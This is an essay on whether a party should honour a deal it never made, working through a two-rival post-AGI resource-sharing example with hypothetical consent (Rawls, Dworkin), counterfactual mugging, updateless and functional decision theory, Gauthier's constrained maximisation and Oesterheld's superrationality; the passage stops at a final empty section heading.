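# Honouring Deals That Were Never Made: Policy Reasoning About Counterfactual Bargains

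## What it means to act on a deal nobody made

A counterfactual deal is the set of terms that parties would have agreed to if they had been able to bargain. They may have had no way to reach each other, no time to negotiate, or nobody to enforce an agreement. If one of them is later able to do what the deal would have required, it has to decide whether an agreement that was never made gives it any reason to do so.

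Versions of this choice arise in several fields. Political philosophers justify institutions by asking what citizens would accept in a suitable negotiation. Judges in patent cases work out the licence fee that an infringer and a patent holder would have agreed to. Decision theorists ask whether an agent should carry out a plan it would have chosen earlier, now that it knows the plan will leave it worse off.

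### Two rivals and 10,000 units

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, gives a simple numerical case in its essay *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026). The essay is about real agreements. The United States and China might agree to share future resources before an "intelligence explosion", a period of very fast AI-driven progress, while neither knows which will become dominant. The arithmetic holds for any two rivals.

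Each side controls 10 units of resources today. Without a deal, one will end up with 10,000 units and the other with 1, and each is equally likely to win. Both value resources by their base-10 logarithm, so every tenfold increase is worth one more point. Winning is therefore worth 4 and losing is worth 0, which makes the gamble worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2. A guaranteed 100 units is also worth 2, so each side would be equally content with that or the gamble. If they agree in advance to split everything evenly, each gets about 5,000 units whoever wins, which is worth about 3.70.

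The whole gain comes from how each side values resources. If 10,000 units were exactly twice as good as 5,000, the gamble would be worth about as much as the even split, and the rivals would have no reason to make a deal. More generally, according to Forethought, when two parties are both risk-averse and their fortunes are not perfectly correlated, some way of sharing the risk leaves each better off by its own standards.

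Forethought concludes that the parties must make such a deal early or not at all. Once the winner of the race holds 10,000 units, the loser has nothing to offer in exchange for a share. Likewise, a homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a policy before lightning strikes the house, but afterwards the insurer has no reason to sell one.

Now suppose the two sides made no deal. One side has won and holds 10,000 units, while the other holds 1. Both would have signed an even split if they had found a way to negotiate it. What does the winner owe the loser?

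Forethought's answer seems to be that the chance has gone. A reader of *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a LessWrong summary of the essay, disagreed and proposed that some kinds of agents don't need a detailed deal in advance. The reader suggested that after the fires, and after much thought, an insurance company could pay everyone whose house burned down and collect a little from everyone else. The reader gave no argument that the people whose houses survived would pay. But the proposal changes the question from how to sign a deal in time to whether anyone needs to sign one.

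### Actual, tacit and counterfactual agreements

An actual agreement is one that the parties made, in speech or in writing, but it need not spell out every term. Commenting on finm's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested that rivals might agree only on general principles of exchange and trust wiser people in the future to interpret them fairly. Those people would have to reconstruct most of the terms, but the rivals would still have consented to the principles.

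John Locke emphasised tacit agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) defines a tacit agreement as one where nobody has agreed explicitly but matters are otherwise as if they had. David Hume's example is two men in a rowing boat who must pull in time to move at all. They do so without exchanging a promise, each assuming that the other will do his part. Enemies can also bargain tacitly, and the economist Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) treats this as part of the same subject as explicit bargaining.

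Unlike the two rivals, the rowers see and adjust to each other's oars, so their conduct is evidence of an understanding. If the rivals had visibly held back during the race, in ways that made sense only if each expected a share at the end, the loser could point to a tacit agreement. In a counterfactual deal, the loser has no such conduct to point to, only a claim about what the two sides would have done in a negotiation that did not take place.

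Social contract theory has long worked with claims of this kind, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract* offers a general scheme for them. Imagined parties choose rules in an imagined setting, and their choice gives real people a reason to comply, to the extent that the real people can share the reasons behind it. In the example, the imagined parties are the rivals before the race, the setting is their negotiation, the rule is an even split, and the real person is the winner. The last condition is the difficult one, because each rival would have signed out of fear of ending with 1 unit, and the winner no longer has that fear.

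A decade earlier, Cotton-Barratt, writing as owencb (2015), had described in *Counterfactual trade* an exchange between a person in the actual situation and a person in an imagined one with the positions reversed. Here, the winner would pay the losing rival, and in the imagined situation, where the rival had won, the rival would pay the winner's losing counterpart. He thought the rule of treating others as you would like them to treat you might have grown out of such exchanges.

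One commenter, Lumifer, objected that nobody can trade with a figment of their own imagination. Another said that people help a friend who will never repay them because they think, "I know they would have done the same for me." Lumifer replied that this is altruism towards a real friend and that the rest is a game inside one's head. The objection seems right about the word "trade", since nothing passes from the imagined rival to the real winner. But the rival is real, and its habits, institutions and record of keeping promises are evidence of what it would have done with 10,000 units. A harder objection came from gjm, who asked what a reversal of positions even means for a slaveowner and a slave, whose society gives them no plausible way to change places. Cotton-Barratt agreed that the idea was underspecified, and added that trade does not require a strict mirror image. The two-rival example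 avoids the problem by assuming that either side could have won.

### Before and after the race

Before the parties learn how things turned out (*ex ante*), the even split raises each rival's prospects from 2 to 3.70. Afterwards (*ex post*), it leaves the winner with 3.70 instead of 4 and the loser with 3.70 instead of 0. The winner's regret at paying would not show that the deal was bad. Forethought points out that every wager and insurance contract has a loser in hindsight, as both parties know when they enter it. It distinguishes this regret from that of someone who later sees that their reasoning was poor even given what they knew at the time.

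The *disagreement point* is what each party gets if they reach no deal. Before the race, it is the gamble, which is worth as much to each side as a guaranteed 100 units. Both sides would therefore refuse a treaty that guaranteed them 50 units each, even though each holds only 10. After the race, the winner's disagreement point is 10,000 units, and no division of the total can give the winner more.

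A deal offers *mutual gain* when it leaves every party better off than at its disagreement point. Each rival needs a little over 100 units, so about 200 units are enough to satisfy both, and Forethought counts the other roughly 9,800 as a surplus to divide by negotiation. At even odds, both rivals would have accepted any split from 1 per cent to 99 per cent. Many different deals would therefore have offered mutual gain, and choosing one takes a further principle, which economists call a bargaining solution.

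A *policy* is a rule that fixes what an agent does in every situation it might face, judged as a whole. "Hand over half if we win" is a policy, and a side can assess it before knowing whether it will ever have to pay. Its value depends on the other side's policy too:

| What each side does if it wins | Value to side A, ex ante | Value to side B, ex ante |
|---|---|---|
| Both hand over half | 3.70 | 3.70 |
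| A hands over half, B keeps everything | 1.85 | 3.85 |
| A keeps everything, B hands over half | 3.85 | 1.85 |
| Both keep everything | 2 | 2 |

Each side does best if it keeps everything while its rival shares, and a side that shares with a rival who would not have shared is slightly worse off than if neither had. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) studies contracts with this structure, in which both players prefer joint compliance to no deal, a player can gain by breaking the contract, and the victim of a breach would have done better without it. The paper describes a "resolute" agent, which evaluates complete plans before choosing one and then carries it out even where deviating has become more beneficial. Such an agent complies because its compliance makes the other player willing to sign.

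That argument does not apply directly to the winner of the race. The paper's players have negotiated a contract that one of them has yet to accept, whereas the winner adopted no plan and has nobody left to persuade. The winner would pay on the basis of the table only if it followed the policy that looked best before it learned the result, whether or not it ever chose that policy. Decision theorists call this updateless choice.

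### Alice's three dollars

The pseudonymous blogger harsimony described a more everyday version in the post "Counterfactual Contracts", dated 16 September 2021 in *Counterfactuals*, GreaterWrong's index of forum posts. A stranger offers to give your friend Alice $3 if you give him $1. If you can phone Alice, the two of you agree to share the money and both come out ahead. If you cannot, you have to guess what she would want and decide for her. If you accept, she may be delighted and pay you back, or she may resent your presuming to know her wishes. She may also be disappointed if she learns that you refused.

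harsimony argues that Alice should honour the arrangement if, looking back, she is glad of it. People will then be more willing to do her favours without asking first, because they are less likely to lose money. She owes nothing for an arrangement that makes her worse off, since otherwise anyone could do her unwanted favours and charge her for them. If the favour was a gamble, she should judge the bet and ignore the result, so she should reward a sound investment that failed but refuse to pay for a lottery ticket. She should also forgive small errors, such as getting her strawberry ice cream when she would have preferred chocolate, though harsimony admits that too much leniency would weaken people's incentive to choose well for her.

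A commenter replied that "contract" is the wrong word and called this speculative agency, in which someone acts on another person's behalf and afterwards presents the result, perhaps with a price, for the other to accept or reject. The commenter also doubted that the decision theory puzzles the post had grouped with it were examples of the same thing. Someone in the thread conceded that including them was a stretch.

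The objection fits Alice well. Her friend spent a real dollar, she received three real ones, and she can accept or refuse the arrangement as it stands. The two rivals are in a different position, because the loser did nothing for the winner. The winner only ever had the prospect of a payment if the race had gone the other way, and only if its rival would in fact have paid. The argument from reputation is also limited here, since a race for nearly all resources may happen only once.

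Two parts of the post do apply to the race: the advice to judge a gamble as it stood before the result, and harsimony's extension of the idea to sharing wealth. Under that extension, a person who has done well shares with another if they predict that the other would have signed an agreement to share beforehand. The winner of the race could adopt this rule unchanged. Whether the winner shares would then depend on a prediction about the rival, and the rule does not explain why someone who has already won should care whether that prediction is true.

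The winner also has to settle several questions that Alice does not. It needs a reason to give anything up, whereas Alice has already received a benefit to pay for. It must judge whether its rival, holding 10,000 units, would have handed over half, while Alice's friend has already performed. Alice knows that the favour cost $1, but the winner has to choose a figure between 100 and 9,900 units, any of which both sides would have accepted at even odds. The winner must also decide when the imagined negotiation took place, because the acceptable terms depend on the odds at the time. If the rivals had met later, when one of them already had a 99 per cent chance of winning, the favourite would have held out for at least 91 per cent of the total, on Forethought's figures.

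## Why keep a deal that was never made

The usual reason to keep a deal is that one agreed to it. The winner of the race agreed to nothing, so the loser can appeal only to what the winner would have agreed to. John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) contains the best-known appeal of this kind, and the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin famously objected to it.

### What hypothetical consent can prove

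To find the principles that should govern a society's basic institutions, Rawls asked which ones people would choose together in a hypothetical meeting behind a veil of ignorance. They would know general facts about economics and psychology but not their own class, race, sex, talents or religion, so nobody could press for principles that favour people like themselves. Rawls argued that they would choose equal basic liberties for all, and would allow inequalities of wealth and power only where these benefit the worst-off.

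Dworkin wrote in *The Original Position* (1973) that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". If someone miscalculates and signs a bad deal, Dworkin counts the fact that they signed as a strong reason to hold them to it. If they never signed, the only reasons left are the ones they would have had for signing, and those may no longer apply.

Dworkin gives the example of a poker game in which the players discover mid-hand that the deck is one card short. One player suggests throwing the hand in. Another refuses because he knows he is going to win, although he would have accepted the suggestion as a rule before the game. For Dworkin, reminding him of this is only a way of saying that abandoning the hand is fair and sensible. If he can answer that claim, the fact that he would have agreed gives him no further reason to abandon the hand. If he would have accepted the rule only because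 he badly wanted to play and the other player insisted, he can reply that he was lucky nobody brought it up.

Another of Dworkin's examples closely resembles the case of the two rivals. Before a horse race, the owner of a ticket on a longshot might do well to sell it for twice what he paid. That doesn't make it fair for someone to take it from him at that price when the longshot is about to win. Selling was in his *antecedent* interest, which depends on what he knew at the time, but not in his *actual* interest. The even split was likewise in both rivals' antecedent interest, but now it is in only the loser's actual interest.

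Dworkin does allow hypothetical consent some role. A doctor who finds a man unconscious and bleeding may give him a transfusion if there is every reason to think he would agree. The man loses nothing by not being asked, because he would have said yes at that moment. Unlike him, the winner of the race can answer, and it may well refuse when asked.

Rawls had already explained why anyone should care about an agreement nobody made. In a passage Dworkin quotes, he says that we do in fact accept the conditions of the imagined choice, or that philosophical reflection might persuade us to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, the imagined choice therefore helps people discover what their existing convictions about justice imply, and imposes no new obligations. Someone who thinks that race and wealth should not decide who may vote already has reason to accept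 whatever follows from that, whether or not they ever consent to it.

The winner could use the two rivals' imagined negotiation in the same way. If it already believes that luck should not decide who gets almost everything, imagining the talks they could have held before the race may help it see what that belief requires. But imagining them gives the winner no reason to change its mind if it believes that the prize belongs to whoever wins.

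Treating the talks as a test of fairness raises a further difficulty. One defence of Rawls is that ignorance merely stops people from bargaining for unfair principles. Dworkin replied that it also changes what is in their interest, by making them cautious. The rivals' ignorance stops either of them from demanding terms designed for the winner, which may be a mark of fairness. But it also makes each want insurance against losing, and the winner no longer has that motive.

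### A hundred dollars after tails

Another argument for keeping unmade deals relies on neither consent nor fairness. In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Vladimir Nesov (2009) imagines that Omega, an entirely honest being that can predict your decisions, tells you it has tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks you for $100. If it had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay the $100 on tails. Your choice has no other consequences.

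Before the toss, the policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, while the policy of refusing is worth nothing. After the coin lands tails, paying costs you $100 and brings you nothing.

If you had known about the game in advance, you could have signed a contract with a third party, agreeing to lose $1,000 if you refused Omega's request. Paying $100 on tails would then be cheaper than refusing, and Omega would foresee that you would pay. But you hear about the game only after the coin has landed. Nesov also rules out two other motives for paying. You will never meet Omega again, so you have no reputation to protect. And the coin is deterministic, so even if there are many parallel worlds, it lands the same way in nearly all of them, and your $100 does not win $10,000 for another version of you.

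Readers of Nesov's post disagreed about what to do. One asked the others to imagine Omega apologising that it would have given them $10,000, but had worked out that they would refuse to pay $100. Anyone who heard this would wish to be the sort of person who pays, and being that sort of person means paying when asked. Another reader objected that Nesov described a different situation, in which the coin has already been tossed and paying now does not make the $10,000 any more likely. Both readers had the facts right, but the first was judging the choice from before the toss and the second from after it.

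### The updateless rule

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) proposed a rule that keeps to the earlier standpoint. Dai treats the agent as a program that takes all its memories and sensations as input and returns a decision as output. The world is a larger program in which the agent's program runs, perhaps in several places. The agent's choice therefore determines what its program does wherever it runs on the same input, and affects anything that depends on the output, such as an accurate prediction of it.

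McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states Dai's improved version compactly. The agent gives each policy *f* a score:

EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, E) × U(E)

Here a policy *f* is a table that gives one response for each possible input. E is one way that all the worlds the agent cares about might unfold, U(E) is how much the agent values it, and M(*f*, E) is the probability of E if the agent follows *f*. For each policy, the agent multiplies M(*f*, E) by U(E) and adds up the products over every E. It picks the policy with the highest total, and when it receives an input, it looks up the response in that policy. The input determines which entry the agent uses but doesn't change the probabilities in the sum.

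When the policy does not affect the probability of each world, the rule amounts to weighting the outcome in each world by its prior probability. The mugging has two such worlds, each with a prior of 0.5. In Dai's version, the agent starts with $100 and Omega asks for money on heads instead of tails. An agent whose policy is to pay ends with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. An agent whose policy is to refuse ends with $100 either way. Paying is again better by an average of $4,950.

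An agent of this kind still learns from experience. In Dai's example, someone draws the balls one by one from an urn that starts with five red and five white. Before each draw, the agent states the probability that the ball will be red, and its answers are scored with a logarithmic rule. The policy with the best average score is to state the proportion of red balls among those left, so after one red ball the agent answers four in nine. An agent that updated its beliefs in the ordinary way would give the same answers. The two agents behave differently only when what happens in one possible history depends on what the agent would do in another, as in the mugging.

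*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) gives a general reason to prefer choosing whole policies. An agent that selects policies can always pick the one an updating agent would follow, but an updating agent cannot always follow the one a policy-selecting agent would pick. If the prior is the right measure, selecting policies therefore does at least as well as updating.

The predictor need not be superhuman. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a game in which a player holds either a high or a low card and may show it to her opponent. She wants her opponent to believe the card is low. If she always shows a low card, her opponent will know that any card she hides is high. To keep a high card secret, she must also hide low ones, even though she seems to have every reason to show them, and accept a worse result when she holds one. The game is equivalent to counterfactual mugging, with an opponent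 who understands her habits in place of Omega.

*Embedded Agency* also points out that the rule makes sense only if the earlier self could have foreseen every possible situation. A prior that covers everything meets this condition by definition, but real rivals never have one, and someone must decide which prior to use for them.

### Precommitment and resolute choice

LessWrong's page on *Updateless Decision Theory* compares the rule with the two most common theories. *Causal decision theory* judges an act by what it would cause, and *evidential decision theory* judges it by what the agent would expect on learning that it had done it. Agents that follow either theory refuse to pay Omega after tails, although they would have seen the value of agreeing if asked beforehand, so their preferences are inconsistent over time.

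One remedy is Nesov's penalty contract, which changes the payoffs so that an agent of either kind will want to pay. Another is resolute choice, a view associated with the philosopher Edward McClennen, in which the agent sticks to the plan it made. This works without a penalty, but only if the agent has already made a plan.

| Agent | Before the toss | After tails | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|---|
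| Updates on what it sees | Does nothing | Keeps the $100 | $0 |
| Updates, but precommits in time | Agrees to lose $1,000 if it refuses | Pays to avoid the penalty | $4,950 |
| Resolute, and plans in time | Decides to pay on tails | Pays because that was the plan | $4,950 |
| Updateless | Does nothing | Pays because the best policy includes paying | $4,950 |

Since the winner of the race neither precommitted nor made a plan, only the last row could give it a reason to share.

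### What "I would have committed" adds

People often explain the updateless rule as doing what you would have committed to. This is misleading if it suggests that the imagined commitment is itself binding. An agent that never signed the penalty contract will not lose $1,000, just as Dworkin's poker player never accepted the rule about short decks. The phrase means only that paying was part of the best policy according to the agent's prior. An updateless agent can act on that judgement without pretending that it once made a promise.

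That judgement depends in turn on the fact that Omega responds to what you would do, whether or not you signed anything. One reader replied to Nesov with a story that helps to show why this matters. A company sells a hundred lottery tickets at $100 each, with a prize of $10,000. When only two tickets are left and nobody has won, its van comes to your house, but you are out. Your friend Bob buys one of the tickets for you. It is worth $5,000 on average when he buys it, but it loses, and Bob asks you for his $100.

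Two readers said they would pay him. Others pointed out that you have a long friendship with Bob and would like him to do the same again, which are reasons nobody has in Omega's case. One reader noticed that, unlike in Omega's case, we don't know whether Bob, if he had won, would have given you the money only if you were someone who would have repaid his $100. If he would have given it to you regardless, a policy of repaying him gained you nothing before the draw. You would have agreed to the purchase in either case, so the fact that you would have agreed cannot be what makes repayment the better policy.

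The best policy also depends on your prior probability of meeting Omega rather than some other agent. A reader of the same post invented No-mega, which gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega and nothing to people who would have paid. If you might meet either of them, then on Nesov's figures, being willing to pay Omega is better as long as the chance of meeting No-mega instead is below about 33 per cent.

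### The objection that the other branch is not real

Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory is closely related to the updateless rule. Its followers ask what would happen if their decision procedure gave different answers, given that the same procedure may also be used elsewhere and at other times. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz explains why he thinks the theory is wrong and why, as a referee, he thought their paper needed major revisions.

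One of Schwarz's examples raises the same problem as counterfactual mugging. You have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely good, though not perfect, at predicting who will pay, and you are certain that you will never be in this position again. Under functional decision theory, you should refuse, because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed in the first place. Schwarz calls this advice insane. "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table," he writes, since you are already facing blackmail.

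After the coin lands tails, nobody will ever receive the $10,000. You know that you will either lose $100 or lose nothing, depending on what you choose. It is hard to see what could justify choosing the worse of two outcomes when there is no uncertainty about either.

Some defenders argue that you can't be certain which branch you are in. A LessWrong user called dxu argued that the person facing the blackmailer might be a hypothetical version of you. Likewise, if Omega makes its prediction by simulating you in detail, you might be the simulation, and paying would then earn the real you $10,000. Schwarz replied that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. Even if dxu is right, the mugging becomes an ordinary gamble for someone who does not know whether they are real or simulated. dxu's argument would not help the two rivals unless one of them had simulated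 the other.

Another commenter argued that with a perfect predictor, nearly all the cases where functional decision theory does worse are impossible, since the blackmailer would never approach someone who refuses. Schwarz answered that he had fallible predictors in mind. The commenter's defence fails in the mugging even if Omega is perfect, because the coin lands tails half the time and everyone willing to pay then loses $100. Defenders of paying therefore have to accept a sure loss in a situation that can occur.

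The most direct reply is that agents who pay do better overall. In a 2022 comment, James compared thought experiments to software tests. Each can be written as a program that takes a strategy and returns a score, and a good decision theory will find the strategy with the highest score. By that test, paying Omega beats refusing by $4,950. Schwarz responded that someone has to decide what counts as passing. He grants that selfish followers of functional decision theory often do better on average across a population. But he would compare agents within the decision problems they actually face, however they came to face them. On that comparison, a person who refuses on tails ends up $100 richer than one who pays. He also notes that if someone set out to punish followers of functional decision theory, an engineer would be wise to build an agent that follows a different theory.

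An opponent can add that the average of $4,950 already counts the heads branch, when the dispute is about whether that branch should still count. Defenders may answer that the point of thinking about such cases is to prepare for them, and that anyone who prepares does not yet know how the coin will land. This is a good reason to become an agent who pays, but it is less clearly a reason for someone to pay if they never considered the matter until Omega appeared.

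A symmetrical version of the game makes it harder to ignore the other branch altogether. Omega asks you for $100 however the coin lands, then gives you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid on the opposite result. People who pay on both results always gain $9,900, while people who refuse on both get nothing. So even if you care only about the real world, it matters to you what you would have done had the coin landed the other way. But in this version you receive the reward in the branch you are in. Nesov's original mugging offers no such reward on tails, so someone could consistently pay in the symmetrical game and refuse in his.

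A commenter on Schwarz's post offered a less flattering example, which Schwarz helped to restate. A woman pays her dog walker the agreed $20 on Monday and asks for $9 back on Friday. She convinces him that she would have paid only $10 if functional decision theory had recommended keeping the $9. Returning it leaves him with $11, so a follower of the theory compares $11 with $10 and returns the $9, although he was entitled to the full $20. Like the mugging, this argument takes no account of who deserves what. The policy case for honouring an unmade deal cannot rely on our sense of fairness, and following it may mean paying people who have no fair claim.

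Functional decision theory also has a technical gap. It requires an agent to suppose that a mathematical function gives an answer other than the one it really gives. Schwarz points out that anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, and that Yudkowsky and Soares do not explain how to calculate probabilities under such a supposition. Dai leaves a similar gap by assigning the task to a "mathematical intuition subroutine" whose workings he treats as an open problem. The missing method hardly matters in the mugging, because the story stipulates that Omega predicts correctly, but it matters much more when the other party is a real rival.

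Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its judgement about the $1 from neutral premises. The two sides mostly agree about the consequences of paying Omega. Someone who could bind themselves before the toss should do so, and someone who pays after tails is $100 poorer. They disagree about whether a person who made no commitment should judge the act in front of them or the policy it belongs to. Calling either standard "rational" doesn't give anyone who holds the other a reason to switch.

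*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) sides with causal decision theory on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has put $1 million in a closed box only if it expected you to leave behind $1,000 in another. The paper proposes debating simpler cases without fantastic elements, such as a lesion that affects the rule people use to decide whether to smoke. It suggests that functional decision theory should agree with causal decision theory that you may as well smoke in this case, because the choices of other people who share your decision rule don't affect you. If this is right, the theories conflict only when what you get depends on how someone else responds to your way of deciding.

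### What the rule tells the winner

The winner of the race is like someone facing Omega after the coin lands tails. Handing over half would lower its score from 4 points to 3.70, so a winner that updates on its victory will keep everything.

An updateless winner reasons from the even odds it had before the race, assuming those are the right odds to use. Under a policy of sharing, it gives up 0.30 points if it wins, or 0.15 on average. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the policy would have brought it if it had lost.

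| What the rival would have done as winner | Value of a policy of sharing | Value of a policy of keeping |
|---|---|---|
| Shared in any case | 3.70 | 3.85 |
| Kept everything in any case | 1.85 | 2 |
| Shared only with a side that would share | 3.70 | 2 |

Under the rule, the winner should share only in the last row. It should keep everything if the rival would have done the same, which is hardly surprising, but also if the rival would have been generous regardless. Gratitude or fairness might lead the winner to reward a generous rival, but the policy argument gives no reason to do so, because the winner would have received its half anyway.

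Concern for the loser could also lead the winner to share, with no reasoning about other branches. Schwarz says that to design a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build a causal decision theorist that cares what happens to others. Sharing lowers the winner's score by 0.30 points and raises the loser's by 3.70, so a winner that valued the loser's points at just over 8 per cent of its own would hand over half.

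A winner without that concern needs evidence that it is in the last row. Nesov could stipulate that Omega's gift depends on your willingness to pay, but the winner has no such guarantee about its rival, which may have known little about the winner's policy and may never have considered what it would do with 10,000 units.

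## Whether the other side would have kept its part

The winner's case for sharing depends on what the loser would have done with 10,000 units, and on whether that would have varied with the winner's own policy. Call the winner A and the loser B. Let *q* be the probability that B, had it won, would have handed over half if A's policy is to share. Let *r* be the same probability if A's policy is to keep everything.

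### How much dependence sharing requires

Before the race, A has an even chance of winning. If its policy is to share, it scores 3.70 when it wins. When it loses, it scores 3.70 with probability *q* and 0 otherwise. If its policy is to keep everything, it scores 4 when it wins, and 3.70 with probability *r* when it loses. The two policies are therefore worth:

Sharing: 0.5 × 3.70 + 0.5 × 3.70*q* = 1.85 + 1.85*q*

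Keeping: 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 3.70*r* = 2 + 1.85*r*

Sharing is better if 1.85(*q* − *r*) is more than 0.15, so *q* − *r* must exceed about 0.08. By sharing, A gives up 0.30 points when it wins and gains 3.70(*q* − *r*) when it loses. The difference *q* − *r* is the *dependence* of B's conduct on A's.

A can have reason to share even if B probably would not have shared. If B would have shared with a sharer 10% of the time and never with a keeper, the dependence is 0.10 and A should share. If B would have shared 95% of the time whatever A was like, the dependence is zero. Evidence that B was generous therefore helps A decide only if it also shows that B's generosity depended on whether A was a sharer.

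The threshold also depends on how quickly extra resources become less valuable as a side gains more of them. At even odds, it equals what the winner loses by sharing divided by what the loser gains.

| How each side values resources | Winner's loss from an even split | Loser's gain | Dependence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-10 logarithm | 0.30 | 3.70 | More than 0.08 |
| Square root | 29.3 | 69.7 | More than 0.42 |
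| In proportion to the amount | 4,999.5 | 4,999.5 | More than 1, which is impossible |

In the last row, the winner gives up exactly what the loser gains. Even if B's policy were certain to match A's, A would only break even by sharing. If B's policy depended any less on A's, A should keep everything.

Smaller gifts need less dependence. If the unmade deal required the winner to hand over only 100 units, giving them up would lose about 0.004 points on the logarithmic scale, and receiving them would gain about 2. A dependence of roughly 0.002 would then be enough. A winner may therefore have reason to give a little even if it doubts that its rival would have responded to its policy at all.

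### Agents who can read one another

If B had won, it would have had 10,000 units. It could have studied A's laws, records and internal plans to work out whether A would have shared, and treated A accordingly. The philosopher David Gauthier relied on this kind of conditional treatment in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), which tries to show that self-interested agents have reason to accept moral constraints.

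Gauthier compares two dispositions. A *straightforward maximiser* always does whatever serves it best, given what it expects others to do. A *constrained maximiser* does its part in a fair and mutually beneficial scheme, but only with those it expects to do theirs. McClennen (2009), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, reports Gauthier's conclusion that it is rational under certain conditions to be a constrained maximiser, even though this means passing up the act with the highest utility. The parties need not have signed the scheme, so the argument can extend to unmade deals.

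If everyone could see everyone else's disposition, constrained maximisers would do better than straightforward maximisers, because they would cooperate with one another and nobody would cooperate with the rest. Straightforward maximisers would do better if dispositions were invisible, because they could benefit from other people's cooperation without cooperating themselves. Gauthier thought real people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions imperfectly but better than by guessing.

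He calculated how good this judgement has to be. Suppose that a share *s* of the population are constrained maximisers. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability *c*. When one meets a straightforward maximiser, it mistakes the other for one of its own kind and suffers exploitation with probability *e*. In all other cases, nobody cooperates. In Gauthier's example, exploiting someone is worth 1, mutual cooperation 2/3, no cooperation 1/3, and being exploited 0. Being a constrained maximiser then pays if:

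*c*/*e* > 2 + (1 − *s*)/*s*

Successful cooperation must be more than three times as likely as exploitation if half the population are constrained maximisers, and more than eleven times as likely if only a tenth are.

The race is far more forgiving. Compared with a world where neither side shares, mutual sharing is worth an extra 1.70 points to each side ex ante. Exploiting a sharer is worth an extra 1.85, and being exploited costs only 0.15. With these figures, Gauthier's condition becomes:

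*c*/*e* > 1.09 + 0.09(1 − *s*)/*s*

If half of A's possible rivals are constrained maximisers, *c* has to be only about 18 per cent larger than *e*. If only a tenth are, the minimum *c* is still less than twice *e*. The sides can be poor judges of each other because a sharer risks very little compared with what it stands to gain.

B would have judged A as it was when A lost. If A had never thought about sharing, B would have had to guess A's decision from its general character. Asking A would not have helped, since every loser has a reason to say that it would have shared. Only evidence from before the result, such as a law or a record of smaller promises kept, would have helped B much. A side that wants its rival's conduct to depend on its own should therefore make its policy visible early. A winner that did not do so can claim less of this dependence now.

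### Similar reasoners who never meet

If A and B think alike, B could also have acted as A did without either side examining the other. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) illustrates this with a game adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people receive the same letter and must reply "C" or "D" without communicating. Anyone who sends C gives each of the other players $2, and anyone who sends D gets $5. The letter adds that the organiser chose the players because they reason similarly about strange problems like this one.

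A player who sends D is $5 better off whatever the others do. But if all twenty send D for that reason, each gets $5 instead of the $38 each would get if they all sent C. Oesterheld argues that a player should send C, because doing so makes it more likely that the others do too. Hofstadter called this way of reasoning *superrationality*. The calculation has the same form as the one for the race. Sending C costs $5 and brings 19 × $2 × (*q* − *r*), so it pays if each of the others is at least about 13 percentage points likelier to send C when the player does.

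The argument is most persuasive when the other nineteen are exact copies of the player. All twenty will then send the same letter, so the only possible results are $38 and $5. As the players become less alike, a player's choice is weaker evidence of what the others will choose. Causal decision theorists deny that this evidence matters even with copies, because sending C does not cause anyone else to send it.

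Oesterheld applies the idea to agents who could never meet. If the universe is large enough, it probably contains many beings who reason much as humans do but want different things. Suppose someone cares only about reducing suffering and lives in a world where little remains. She could reduce it slightly further, or she could create a society full of art and science that distant agents would value a hundred times as much. Somewhere else, an art lover whose world already has plenty of art could relieve a great deal of suffering while giving up little they care about. If she helps the art lover, she has reason to expect that the art lover helps her too. She should even help agents who have no way of helping her, because her choice may also be linked to the choices of others who can.

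Even a weak link between one agent's choice and the choices of others can be enough if there are many other agents. Oesterheld supposes that 99.99 per cent of agents ignore such arguments. If a billion others remain, and one agent's cooperation makes each of them 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate, that agent can expect ten million more cooperators. Free riders also benefit, but the policy can still be worth following.

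The two rivals cannot make up for a weak link between their choices in this way, because each has only one counterpart. Oesterheld thinks the conditions for superrationality rarely hold on Earth, where people usually have better evidence about one another than their own choices provide. He also points out that in a large group, choices cannot on average be strongly opposed, although they can all be strongly aligned. But with only two agents, one may reliably do the opposite of the other.

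The link between A's choice and its rivals' choices also depends on A's reasons. If A shares because it accepts an argument about similar reasoners, its choice is evidence about rivals who take such arguments seriously, but not about those who dismiss them. A also can't improve on the deal by adopting the rule that every winner except A should share. Oesterheld imagines a player called Dennis who tries this, and notes that the same reasoning would lead another player, Dana, to exempt herself.

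Learning too much can destroy the link altogether. In another of Oesterheld's stories, a player is about to post a C when the postal worker, who predicts these games almost perfectly, reveals that 18 of the other 19 players will send D. She can now learn almost nothing new about their choices from her own, so she has no reason to send C. The same would be true if the postal worker had said that everyone else was cooperating. All the players hear a prediction of this kind, nearly all switch to D, and they end up worse off than if the postal worker had kept quiet.

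Oesterheld's remedy is again the updateless rule, which is to choose as one would have committed to choosing before hearing the news. This rule is demanding for A. Suppose A searches B's archives after the race and finds a plan to keep everything. If A's only reason to share was that the two sides think alike, the plan removes that reason. An updateless A might still give B 5,000 units, knowing that B would have given it nothing, because a policy of sharing regardless of what the archives contain looked best beforehand.

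### Distant cooperation as a bargain

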